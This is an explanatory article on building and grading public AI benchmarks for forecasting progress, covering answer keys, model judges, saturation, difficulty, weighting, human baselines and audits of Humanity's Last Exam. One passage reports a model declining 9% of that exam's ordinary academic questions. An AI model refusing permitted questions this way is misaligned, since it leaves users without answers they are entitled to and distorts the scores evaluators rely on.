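# Designing public task benchmarks to forecast AI progress, and handling ambiguous grading

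## What a task benchmark is and what forecasters use it for

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers write a set of tasks, give it to each system and score every system by the same rule, so that results from different years can be compared. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair, or passages with questions about their meaning. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish the scores when they release it. Journalists, buyers and regulators then use the scores. Forecasters use them too, because they are among the few pieces of evidence about AI progress that are public, dated and numerical.

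People use the word "benchmark" loosely. A stricter term is *task battery*, which means a fixed list of tasks that every system under test receives, with one scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adopts a definition of a task as a mapping from inputs to outputs, specified by one or more datasets. On this definition, "reading comprehension" in a given battery means the passages, questions and recorded answers in one particular file. The score alone cannot show whether success on that file carries over to reading in general.

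### From a question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, illustrates the parts of a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity's Last Exam* how they built and marked it. Each question is an *item*. The reply to one item must be the number of paired tendons that a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The contributor of each question also had to submit the correct answer and a written rationale. The *answer key* records the correct answer, or the set of acceptable answers, for each item.

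A tester sends the item to a model inside a *prompt*, the full text the model receives. The prompt does not include the answer key. Phan and colleagues required every reply to contain an explanation, a final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

The *grader* decides whether an answer is marked correct. It can be a program, a person, a panel or another model. For the hummingbird item, a program that compares two numerals would probably be enough. But such a program would fail on a mathematics item whose key is cos(π/n) / (2(1 + cos(π/n))) if a model answered cot(π/n) / (2 cot(π/2n)). The two expressions are equal by a half-angle identity, but they look different as text. Phan and colleagues therefore used a *model judge*, a language model working as the grader. They instructed it to extract the final answer, compare it with the key and mark "yes" for a match (or a number within a small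 margin) and "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity. It worked through the trigonometric identity and marked "yes". The instructions also told the judge not to solve the problem itself or argue for an answer other than the recorded one. The grade therefore measures agreement with the key, so if the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong.

The score is usually the share of items on which the grader accepted the answer:

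$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here *n* is the number of items, and *g* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. In a benchmark of 2,500 items, each item is worth 0.04 percentage points. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides the procedure into selecting the items, scoring each one and aggregating the results. A change in any of these steps can change the overall score even if the model stays the same.

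It's hard to judge a benchmark's difficulty from a percentage score alone, so many benchmarks come with a *human baseline*, the score of a described group of people working under stated conditions. The usual figure for human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, is about 90%. A baseline depends on who was tested. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that the builders of the science test GPQA had experts try one another's questions, and so could confirm that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. A chemist's score and a physicist's score on those questions are both human baselines, so a forecast that AI will reach "human level" on them needs to specify which one.

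The conditions of the test matter for machines as well. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, breaks a benchmark result into parts, in outline as follows:

$$\text{observed score} = f(\text{ability};\ \text{test conditions}) + \text{noise}$$

The conditions are the benchmark and its version, the prompt or agent set-up, the budget of computing resources and the judge. The ability is what people want to know about, and it belongs to one model on one date. The equation is a checklist of what must stay constant before two scores are comparable; nobody fits it to data. Changing one condition can change a score substantially. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of test results for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 56.8% on the exam of that name without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and other aids.

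### Fixed and replenished, public and held-out

A fixed battery always keeps the same items. This makes scores from different years comparable, at least in principle, but it also lets developers optimise their systems for those items. The organisers of a replenished battery keep the test fresh by retiring old items and adding new ones, but a score of 60% in 2028 may then refer to harder or easier questions than 60% in 2026. Costa's remedy is to test a common group of systems on both versions and estimate how one scale maps onto the other. Phan and colleagues paired the fixed question set of Humanity's Last Exam with plans for HLE-Rolling, a version that they would update with corrections and new questions.

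Organisers also choose how much to publish. Anyone can inspect a public item, check its answer and train a system on it, either deliberately or by collecting web pages that include a copy. *Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a system's training data. To prevent it, organisers can keep some items unpublished as a *held-out set*. Phan and colleagues released their 2,500 questions and kept a separate private set. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, its developer has probably fitted it to the test.

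### Saturation

Secrecy does not stop a test from becoming too easy. *Saturation* is the state in which scores lie so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a measurement. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the amount of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

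$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* approaches 1 as the gap becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which they count as high saturation.

That count depends on how the standard error is computed. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute it as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items. If the best model scores 92% on a 2,500-item test and the fifth best scores 90%, treating the test as 50 items gives an index of about 0.88, which is highly saturated. Counting all 2,500 items gives an index of about 0.002, which means the test separates the models well. The ranking of benchmarks is more trustworthy than the count, because in the paper's sensitivity check the ranking hardly changes between the two methods, while only 18% of the 60 benchmarks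 stay in the same category.

The same paper distinguishes saturation from stagnation and from reaching the human baseline. A test has *stagnated* when the leading models all cluster at, say, 30%, and it may start to separate models again when a new kind of system arrives. A model can reach the human baseline without saturating the test, because models can still differ above that baseline.

Scores can climb quickly. The best score on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview has since reached 56.8% without tools, according to the online summary mentioned earlier. The first scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that models could answer at the time. MMLU took longer, rising from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),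 a review of the field. Once scores are that high, developers tend to stop reporting them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU score in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, though it adds that developers may also drop a test because of cost or positioning. A forecaster's data series can therefore end just when the forecast is due. Burnham is relaxed about saturation, arguing that even a test that models pass on the day of its release replaces a vague impression of their ability with a number. That is a fair point about measuring current ability, but scores on such a test have no room to rise when models improve.

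### Three uses in forecasting

The most direct use is to predict the score itself. Phan and colleagues, for example, wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on their exam by the end of 2025. To be graded as a forecast, that statement would also need to specify whether the model may use tools and whose test run counts. Costa holds that a dated forecast needs comparable scores, an exact target, a variable along which progress is measured (such as time or training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model), and a rule for when a system has crossed the threshold. Forecasters put such details into *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true.

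Forecasters, including Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also extrapolate from past scores. A single benchmark gives them a useful trend over only a short range. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model the score as an S-shaped function of the distance between a system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability rose through five equally spaced levels, from far below the test's difficulty to far above it, a typical S-curve might give scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A forecaster who saw only the first two would expect slow progress, and one who extended a straight line through the middle scores would predict scores above 100%. To avoid this, Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, a *capability index*. It is less clear what any such trend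 shows about general intelligence, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes of benchmark scores in general.

Forecasters also use scores as evidence on whether progress will be gradual or abrupt, and this use matters most in arguments about safety. Progress is gradual if capability keeps roughly to its earlier pace, or changes pace slowly enough for people to notice and adjust. It is abrupt if a large part of the gain arrives in a short time relative to that earlier pace. *Rapid capability gains* are progress much faster than the earlier trend, whether sudden or sustained. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best systems gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its GPT-5. A new model 0.55 units above the previous best, released one month after it, would be a sudden gain, even if the old pace then resumed.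 A rise of 1.1 units a year for several years would be a sustained gain, even if no single release looked remarkable.

Because of the S-curve, the jump from 12% to 50% in the five scores above would look abrupt to anyone watching only that test, even though the underlying progress was perfectly even. Real surges do seem to occur. Burnham counts roughly three: around GPT-4, around the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), and with the recent coding agents. People still disagree about how much these surges support the expectation of an abrupt takeoff.

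People want public tests for rapid gains mainly because they worry that AI systems will take over AI research and so speed up their own improvement. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes this kind of runaway growth as one possible result of automated research, and proposes a broad set of benchmarks on AI research tasks as a leading indicator. The most consequential research happens inside a few companies that outsiders cannot see into well. A test that outsiders can run, or at least inspect, gives governments and independent researchers some evidence of their own and, if it works, does so early enough for them to act. Epoch AI also notes that such tests are expensive to run at a realistic scale, and that outsiders' limited view of these companies makes it hard to know what a realistic task would be.

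### When the marking decides the forecast

All of these uses depend on how the benchmark is graded. For example, a forecast might predict that some system will score at least 90% on a set of 200 reading questions by the end of 2027. The best system gives 176 answers that everyone accepts and 16 that everyone rejects. The other eight are answers to *ambiguous items*, on which competent, careful people defend different answers or different grades. The forecast fails if the grader rejects all eight (88%), but comes true if the grader accepts them (92%) or removes those items (176 out of 192, or 91.7%). Half credit gives exactly 90%, which is enough for this forecast but would not be if it said "more than" instead of "at least".

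Eight items in 200, or 4%, is a modest allowance, given that Phan and colleagues estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Disputes can arise over how to score refusals as well as over what an answer means. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 9% of the questions in that exam, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. The model ranked at or near the top across several independent test suites when testers let another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions it had refused, but its ranking fell significantly when testers scored refusals as failures.

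## Choosing the tasks

The choices designers make before testing any system determine much of what forecasters can learn from a benchmark. Designers name an ability, decide which tasks belong to it, and pick some of those tasks. They also choose how hard the tasks should be, how much each one counts, and which people will provide the human baseline. Each choice has a drawback, usually greater expense or narrower coverage, and later analysis can correct only some of the mistakes.

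### A list from 2016

AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) is an early list of tasks written for forecasters. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts on the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of the 32 tasks. Some can be graded with little more than a stopwatch or a mark sheet. In one, a two-legged robot must beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. In another, an AI must match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition whose problems have known solutions.

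Other entries depend on taste. One requires "good answers" to factual questions with no definite correct answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor. Another requires a system to explain a machine's moves in a computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete" to a layman. The list doesn't specify who judges the answers or how many laymen to ask.

Levermore (2023) revisited the list in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The interval is wide for past events, partly because laboratories may not disclose what their systems can do, and partly because, as Levermore admits, the verdicts were "a little subjective". Both of the loosely worded tasks were among the ten, while the race and the Putnam were not. The Putnam verdict is now out of date, since AI mathematics has gone well beyond student competitions,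 but anyone can update it by grading a system's answers. Someone who rejected the 2023 verdict on "good answers", however, could still reject it today on the same grounds, however much the answers have improved.

Wording can also seem more precise than it is. One task was to play poker "well enough to win" the World Series of Poker, and Levermore counted it as achieved. But mediocre players sometimes win poker tournaments by luck, so the phrase doesn't specify a level of skill. The ten tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage later bet on also mix precise and loose wording.

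### Naming the ability

Even a perfectly checkable task may be poor evidence of the ability people care about. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it applies to "reasoning" in a language model for the same reason.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed nearly half of the definitions as contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are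 rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, several of which forecasters use.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Its designers presented it as a probe of informal reasoning and noted that the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic, but solving the problems also takes arithmetic. A forecaster who predicts better "reasoning" and uses GSM8K to measure it could therefore be right only because models had become better at multiplication. Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much each problem demands of each skill, and accepting an unevaluated expression such as 12 × 37 as the answer so that calculation errors don't count. They consider GSM8K a generally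 valid test of grade-school mathematics, but ask for more justification when people use the results as evidence of logical reasoning.

Many other benchmarks require abilities that their designers did not set out to measure. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scoring guides, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or a branch of knowledge, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 test items.

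One way to avoid this is to choose the abilities first and then find tasks that test them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. They take ten broad abilities, including working memory and visual processing, from a theory that psychologists built on a century of test results, and then specify tasks for each. This approach requires a lot of testing. A designer who claims to measure only skill at grade-school word problems needs only one file of questions, but the results are much less useful for forecasting general intelligence.

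### From a population to a sample

After choosing the ability, benchmark designers need to define the *population*, meaning all the tasks that would count as using it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, shows how much work a careful definition takes. It started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector it took the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of their tasks were digital, which left 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and matched them against O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what jobs involve.

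The definition also limits what the score covers. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work from GDPval, along with tasks that need proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or communication with other people. They also put the full context of each task in the prompt. A forecast that AI will match lawyers on GDPval is therefore about drafting documents from a complete file, which is only part of what lawyers do.

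Most designers have started from what is easy to test. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations, and human annotators agreed with its choices about 90% of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples were in management and 0.3% in law, although they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't broaden coverage much. SWE-bench's 2,294 programming problems cover 13.0% of the work categories, while GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8%.

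Ideally, a designer would draw tasks at random from the population. Bean and colleagues found that only 7.0% of benchmarks relied on random sampling alone, while 12.3% relied entirely on existing datasets. Choosing tasks for convenience can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. For example, AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

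A task on the 2016 list poses a similar difficulty by requiring AI to outperform professional game testers on "all Atari games". Researchers normally use a standard set of 57, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on every one of them. Hundreds of Atari games exist, so the grade depends on how well those 57 represent the rest. Levermore still marked the task as not reached in 2023.

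Wider coverage takes a lot of work and is never complete. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents 83 further tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. The median new task takes an expert an estimated 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and the combined collection still covers only 80 occupations. Zhou and colleagues argue that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people do with a general-purpose model. A narrow, clearly described population of tasks is usually enough for a forecast, provided that the forecaster's claim is equally narrow.

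### Spreading the difficulty

The mix of easy and hard tasks affects how fast progress appears to be. Suppose that a system's ability *a* rises by exactly one unit a year, from 1 in year 1 to 5 in year 5, and that its chance of success on a task of difficulty *d* follows the kind of S-curve that Ho and colleagues use:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If every task has difficulty 3, the expected score is simply this probability with *d* = 3. If the difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 6, the expected score is the average of the curve over that range:

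$$\frac{1}{6}\int_0^6 \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1+e^{a}}{1+e^{a-6}}$$

| Year | Every task at difficulty 3 | Difficulties spread from 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 22% |
| 2 | 27% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 88% | 78% |

The same steady progress looks more abrupt on the first test. Its score rises by 23 points in each of the two middle years, while the score on the second test never rises by more than 15 points in a year. A forecaster who defined a sudden jump as more than 20 points in a year would record two jumps on the first test and none on the second.

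A wide spread of difficulty makes some tasks less useful, because those far too easy or far too hard for a system provide little information about its ability. In year 3 of this example, a designer would need about 166 of the spread tasks to measure the system's ability as precisely as 100 tasks of difficulty 3 would. By year 6, the designer would instead need about 180 tasks of difficulty 3 to match 100 of the spread ones. A company comparing two similar models this month may prefer the concentrated test, but a forecaster who wants a series lasting several years should choose the spread.

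Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks have too few items at some levels of the ability their designers claimed to measure. METR's software tasks, by contrast, cover a wide range. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues combined 170 tasks that take skilled people from one second to 30 hours. They point out that designers often choose tasks because current models fail them, as with Humanity's Last Exam, and that this biases the comparison between models and people. It probably also bunches the difficulties just above what current systems can do, which would produce the steep rise of the first test.

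Another shortcut is to bundle easy tasks together. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as passed only if all ten are right. It requires no more mathematical skill than a single addition, but it looks harder because a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time, independently, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

### Leaving room above current systems

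A forecaster also needs the test to last until the forecast is due. Reasoning benchmarks have traditionally shared four features: the tasks are text only, they take people little time, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) argues that this approach is obsolete because models have saturated so many such tests. It recommends dropping at least one of the four features.

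Dropping the requirement that tasks be text-only is the easiest option. Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the manual where each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%, and people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. One person can still build a test like this in a week.

This kind of headroom may not last, though. Epoch AI suggested that the ARC-AGI puzzles arguably belong in the same group. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the newest of them, a collection of small video games that players must work out without instructions. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

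Longer tasks, such as large software projects or a long series of strategy games, can still be scored clearly. But they cost more to run, whether people or AI systems do them, so a designer can include fewer of them and each one has more influence on the score.

Designers who choose tasks that are hard to grade can sometimes use an existing system of judging. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Where no such system exists, grading can take a lot of expert time. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare each model's work with a human expert's, nine times for each of 220 tasks. At over an hour per comparison, that is about 2,000 hours for one model. An advantage of grading by comparison is that the test has no fixed ceiling, because the designers can replace the human opponent with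 a stronger model. But a 50% win rate means something different against a new opponent, so someone has to link the old and new scores, as they would after replacing tasks in a test battery.

The last option is to choose tasks that experts can't yet do. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. A system that solves one has done something new. However, the forecaster has no human baseline, and the percentage of problems solved is often not meaningful. Each problem also works only once, because a known solution can contaminate later tests.

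For forecasting, easy grading is probably the most important of the four properties to keep. Losing one of the others raises the cost or rules out a comparison with people, whereas unclear grading can leave the outcome of the forecast in dispute.

### Setting the weights

The simplest rule counts every task equally, but this gives the most influence to the most common kind of task. Kwa and colleagues grouped similar tasks into families and weighted each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of 16 times.

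Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities 10% of the total to favour breadth. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. If the total had included only general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, they would have scored 60% and 97%. A forecaster would think this narrower test was nearly saturated, but that the full test had years of room left.

Weights can also change the apparent speed of progress. ARC-AGI-3 weights the five levels of a game from 1 for the easiest to 5 for the hardest. It also divides a human baseline for the number of moves by the number the system makes, and squares the result. A system that finishes only the first three levels, using twice as many moves as the baseline, earns a quarter of the credit for each, or 10% for the game. If its successor finishes the same three levels in half the moves, the score rises to 40%. With equal weights and no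 squaring, the scores would have been 30% and 60%. The foundation reasonably wants to penalise blind trial and error, but a fourfold rise in score need not mean a fourfold improvement in anything else. Designers can reduce this problem by publishing the result for each task, so that others can apply different weights.

### Collecting a human baseline

Who to test depends on the claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. That would suit a claim about general human ability, whereas GDPval needed experienced professionals. The choice of professionals also matters. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so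 a task that takes a maintainer an hour could take a contractor more than a working day.

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually well-described human baseline. The foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140 each for attending, at least $55,890 in total, plus $5 for each game they solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports almost the same rates for 407 participants in tests of the previous version. The bonus led a few people in the ARC-AGI-3 study to rush through the games and abandon the hard ones to try more of the easy ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions.

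Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule. Many games had six or more successful players, but a typical person working through the whole set would score well below 100%.

Whether models appear to outperform people can depend on the test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people 960 questions about images under four sets of conditions. Accuracy was 66.9% when participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. On a subset of questions, replacing a choice between two answers with the original answer options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points.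 Kang and colleagues recommend the untimed condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. People could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see.

Few designers report enough for a reader to make such adjustments. Of the 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a report should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible.

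Timing people on every task is often too expensive. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours of skilled work, and still had to rely on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The cost grows with the length of the tasks. Getting two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours if every attempt succeeded, and about twice that if half failed. It is also getting harder to recruit people, because programmers who use AI every day are reluctant to spend a week working without it.

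## Writing the questions and checking the answer key

After choosing the tasks, designers write the questions and record an answer to each. For Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. They asked for precise, solvable questions with short answers that a grader could compare with the key, and they banned open-ended questions and matters of opinion. They also offered $500,000 in prizes, according to the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Even so, experts disputed about 15% of the public answers.

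### Wrong keys, missing conditions and ambiguity

Sometimes the question is sound but the recorded answer is false. One item in the exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a "draft" model proposes the next piece of text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the target accepts when the same model plays both parts. The chance of acceptance for a piece of text *t* is

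$$r = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

With identical models the ratio is 1, so the target accepts every time. The answer key gave an acceptance rate below 1, on the grounds that the hardware computes the two passes slightly differently. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the exam by the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the answer to exactly 1.

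An *underspecified* question leaves out something the solver needs. For example, a question might ask for a patient's body mass index but give only the weight. More often, the writer and the solver fill the gap with different conventions. Another item in the exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer was oganesson. Oganesson is an artificial element, and physicists have made only a handful of atoms of it. A chemist who counts only natural elements would answer radon. The writer could have prevented that dispute by adding "including artificial elements", though some chemists also doubt that oganesson would behave like a noble gas.

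Competent people disagree about a truly ambiguous item even when they have all the information the writer meant to give them. For example, a story might say that a clerk found a wallet, glanced round the empty shop and put it in a drawer, and the item might ask whether the clerk meant to keep it. Another sentence in the story could make the answer clear, but then the item would no longer test the intended inference. Such disagreements are common in reading tests, and correcting the answer key does not resolve them.

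Designers can correct a wrong key or add a missing condition. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of a medical calculation test, suggests keeping questions that nobody can answer, changing their key to "not available" and warning models in the prompt that some items have no answer. A model then earns credit for declining to invent a number, which is what a doctor would want.

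### How a difficulty filter collects errors

Humanity's Last Exam tested each submitted question on several leading models. It kept a short-answer question only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met these criteria.

This filter tends to keep questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question counts as failing it. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

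Human reviewers then have to find the errors. The exam's reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but they mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines, and the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. This was understandable with 13,000 specialised questions, but it meant that only the contributor was certain to have worked through the answer.

Errors also pass from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which examined seven benchmarks, traced some wrong labels to older datasets whose mistakes the designers had copied. A forecaster who treats two tests with shared errors as independent evidence may be counting the same mistake twice.

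### A checking procedure

The best check is to have another expert answer the question without seeing the key. A reviewer who reads the recorded answer and its rationale first can easily miss an error if the rationale is plausible. Having experts cross-check GPQA was expensive, but Greg Burnham says on Epoch AI's podcast that it was worth the cost.

One solver isn't enough, though. Suppose that 6% of the keys are wrong and that an expert answers 95% of questions correctly. The expert will disagree with nearly all of the wrong keys. The expert will also mistakenly disagree with 5% of the right ones, which adds disagreements on another 4.7% of the test. So only a little over half of the disagreements will be errors in the key.

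A second expert, who sees neither the key nor the first answer, makes the disagreements easier to interpret:

- If both experts give the same answer and the key differs, the key is probably wrong.
- If the experts differ from each other and from the key, the question may be underspecified or ambiguous.
- If one expert agrees with the key, the other has probably slipped.

Someone then has to read the arguments, preferably with the question's author. A vote is a poor substitute, because one person may know something that the others don't. The exam's organisers describe cases in which a single reviewer remembered a decades-old paper that was essential to confirm an answer.

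Designers should also run strong systems on every item and recheck any item where the systems agree on an answer that differs from the key. This takes little effort, but its accuracy varies widely. The seven-benchmark audit used *item response theory*, a statistical method that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's properties. The method flags an item if able systems do unexpectedly badly on it. The audit applied it to answers from 114 models, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

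*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, used a cruder rule that did much worse. The rule flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated verifier checked about 1,000 flagged questions and found a wrong key in 23.8% of them. In 65.4%, the key was right and the models had made the same mistake.

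Models are also unreliable as the final authority. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) asked three models to re-examine pairs of chatbot replies, where the key recorded which reply a person had preferred. All three agreed on only 48% of the pairs. One model confirmed 191 errors in the key, at least two confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. An auditor who relied on a single model could therefore report five times as many errors as one who required all three to agree.

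The last step is to publish a log of corrections that gives the old answer, the new answer, the reason and the date. Zhai and colleagues record whether they changed the question, the solution or the answer, and what kind of error they found. The organisers of the original exam invited the public to report errors and checked each report by hand, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

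### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers had audited older tests before Humanity's Last Exam appeared. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues published cleaned "platinum" versions of a group of established benchmarks, including some reading tests. Models already did well on most of those tests, so errors in the answer keys accounted for a noticeable share of their remaining failures. Researchers gave Humanity's Last Exam similar scrutiny while models still scored low on it.

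In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, used a literature-searching agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to Ríos's summary of the results, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the recorded answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

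The exam's organisers replied with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18% of them. When they counted every question to which even one expert objected, the figure was 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They also argued that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, which a literature search cannot confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option listed, whereas outside reviewers had looked for evidence that an answer was correct independently of the other options.

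The point about lone objectors is a good one. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound questions, independently, at least one will object to 14% of them. The argument from laboratory experience is less helpful to a forecaster. The contributor may well be right, but if outsiders can't check the answer, they can't settle a dispute about the score either. 18% is still a high rate of disagreement for questions that are supposed to have one indisputable answer.

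The 15.4% estimate for the whole public set came from the second of two rounds of checking. In the first, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to solve 200 questions in full, then discussed apparent errors with the students and the question writers until they reached consensus. They removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on 200 more. A sample of that size leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way.

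Alibaba's audit covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer and solution separately, and models attempted each item eight times. Internal experts then passed 668 items without changes. For the flawed items that seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections that had to preserve what the question was meant to test. A final group of experts chose between the corrections or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired items and left 689 whose validity the auditors could not determine.

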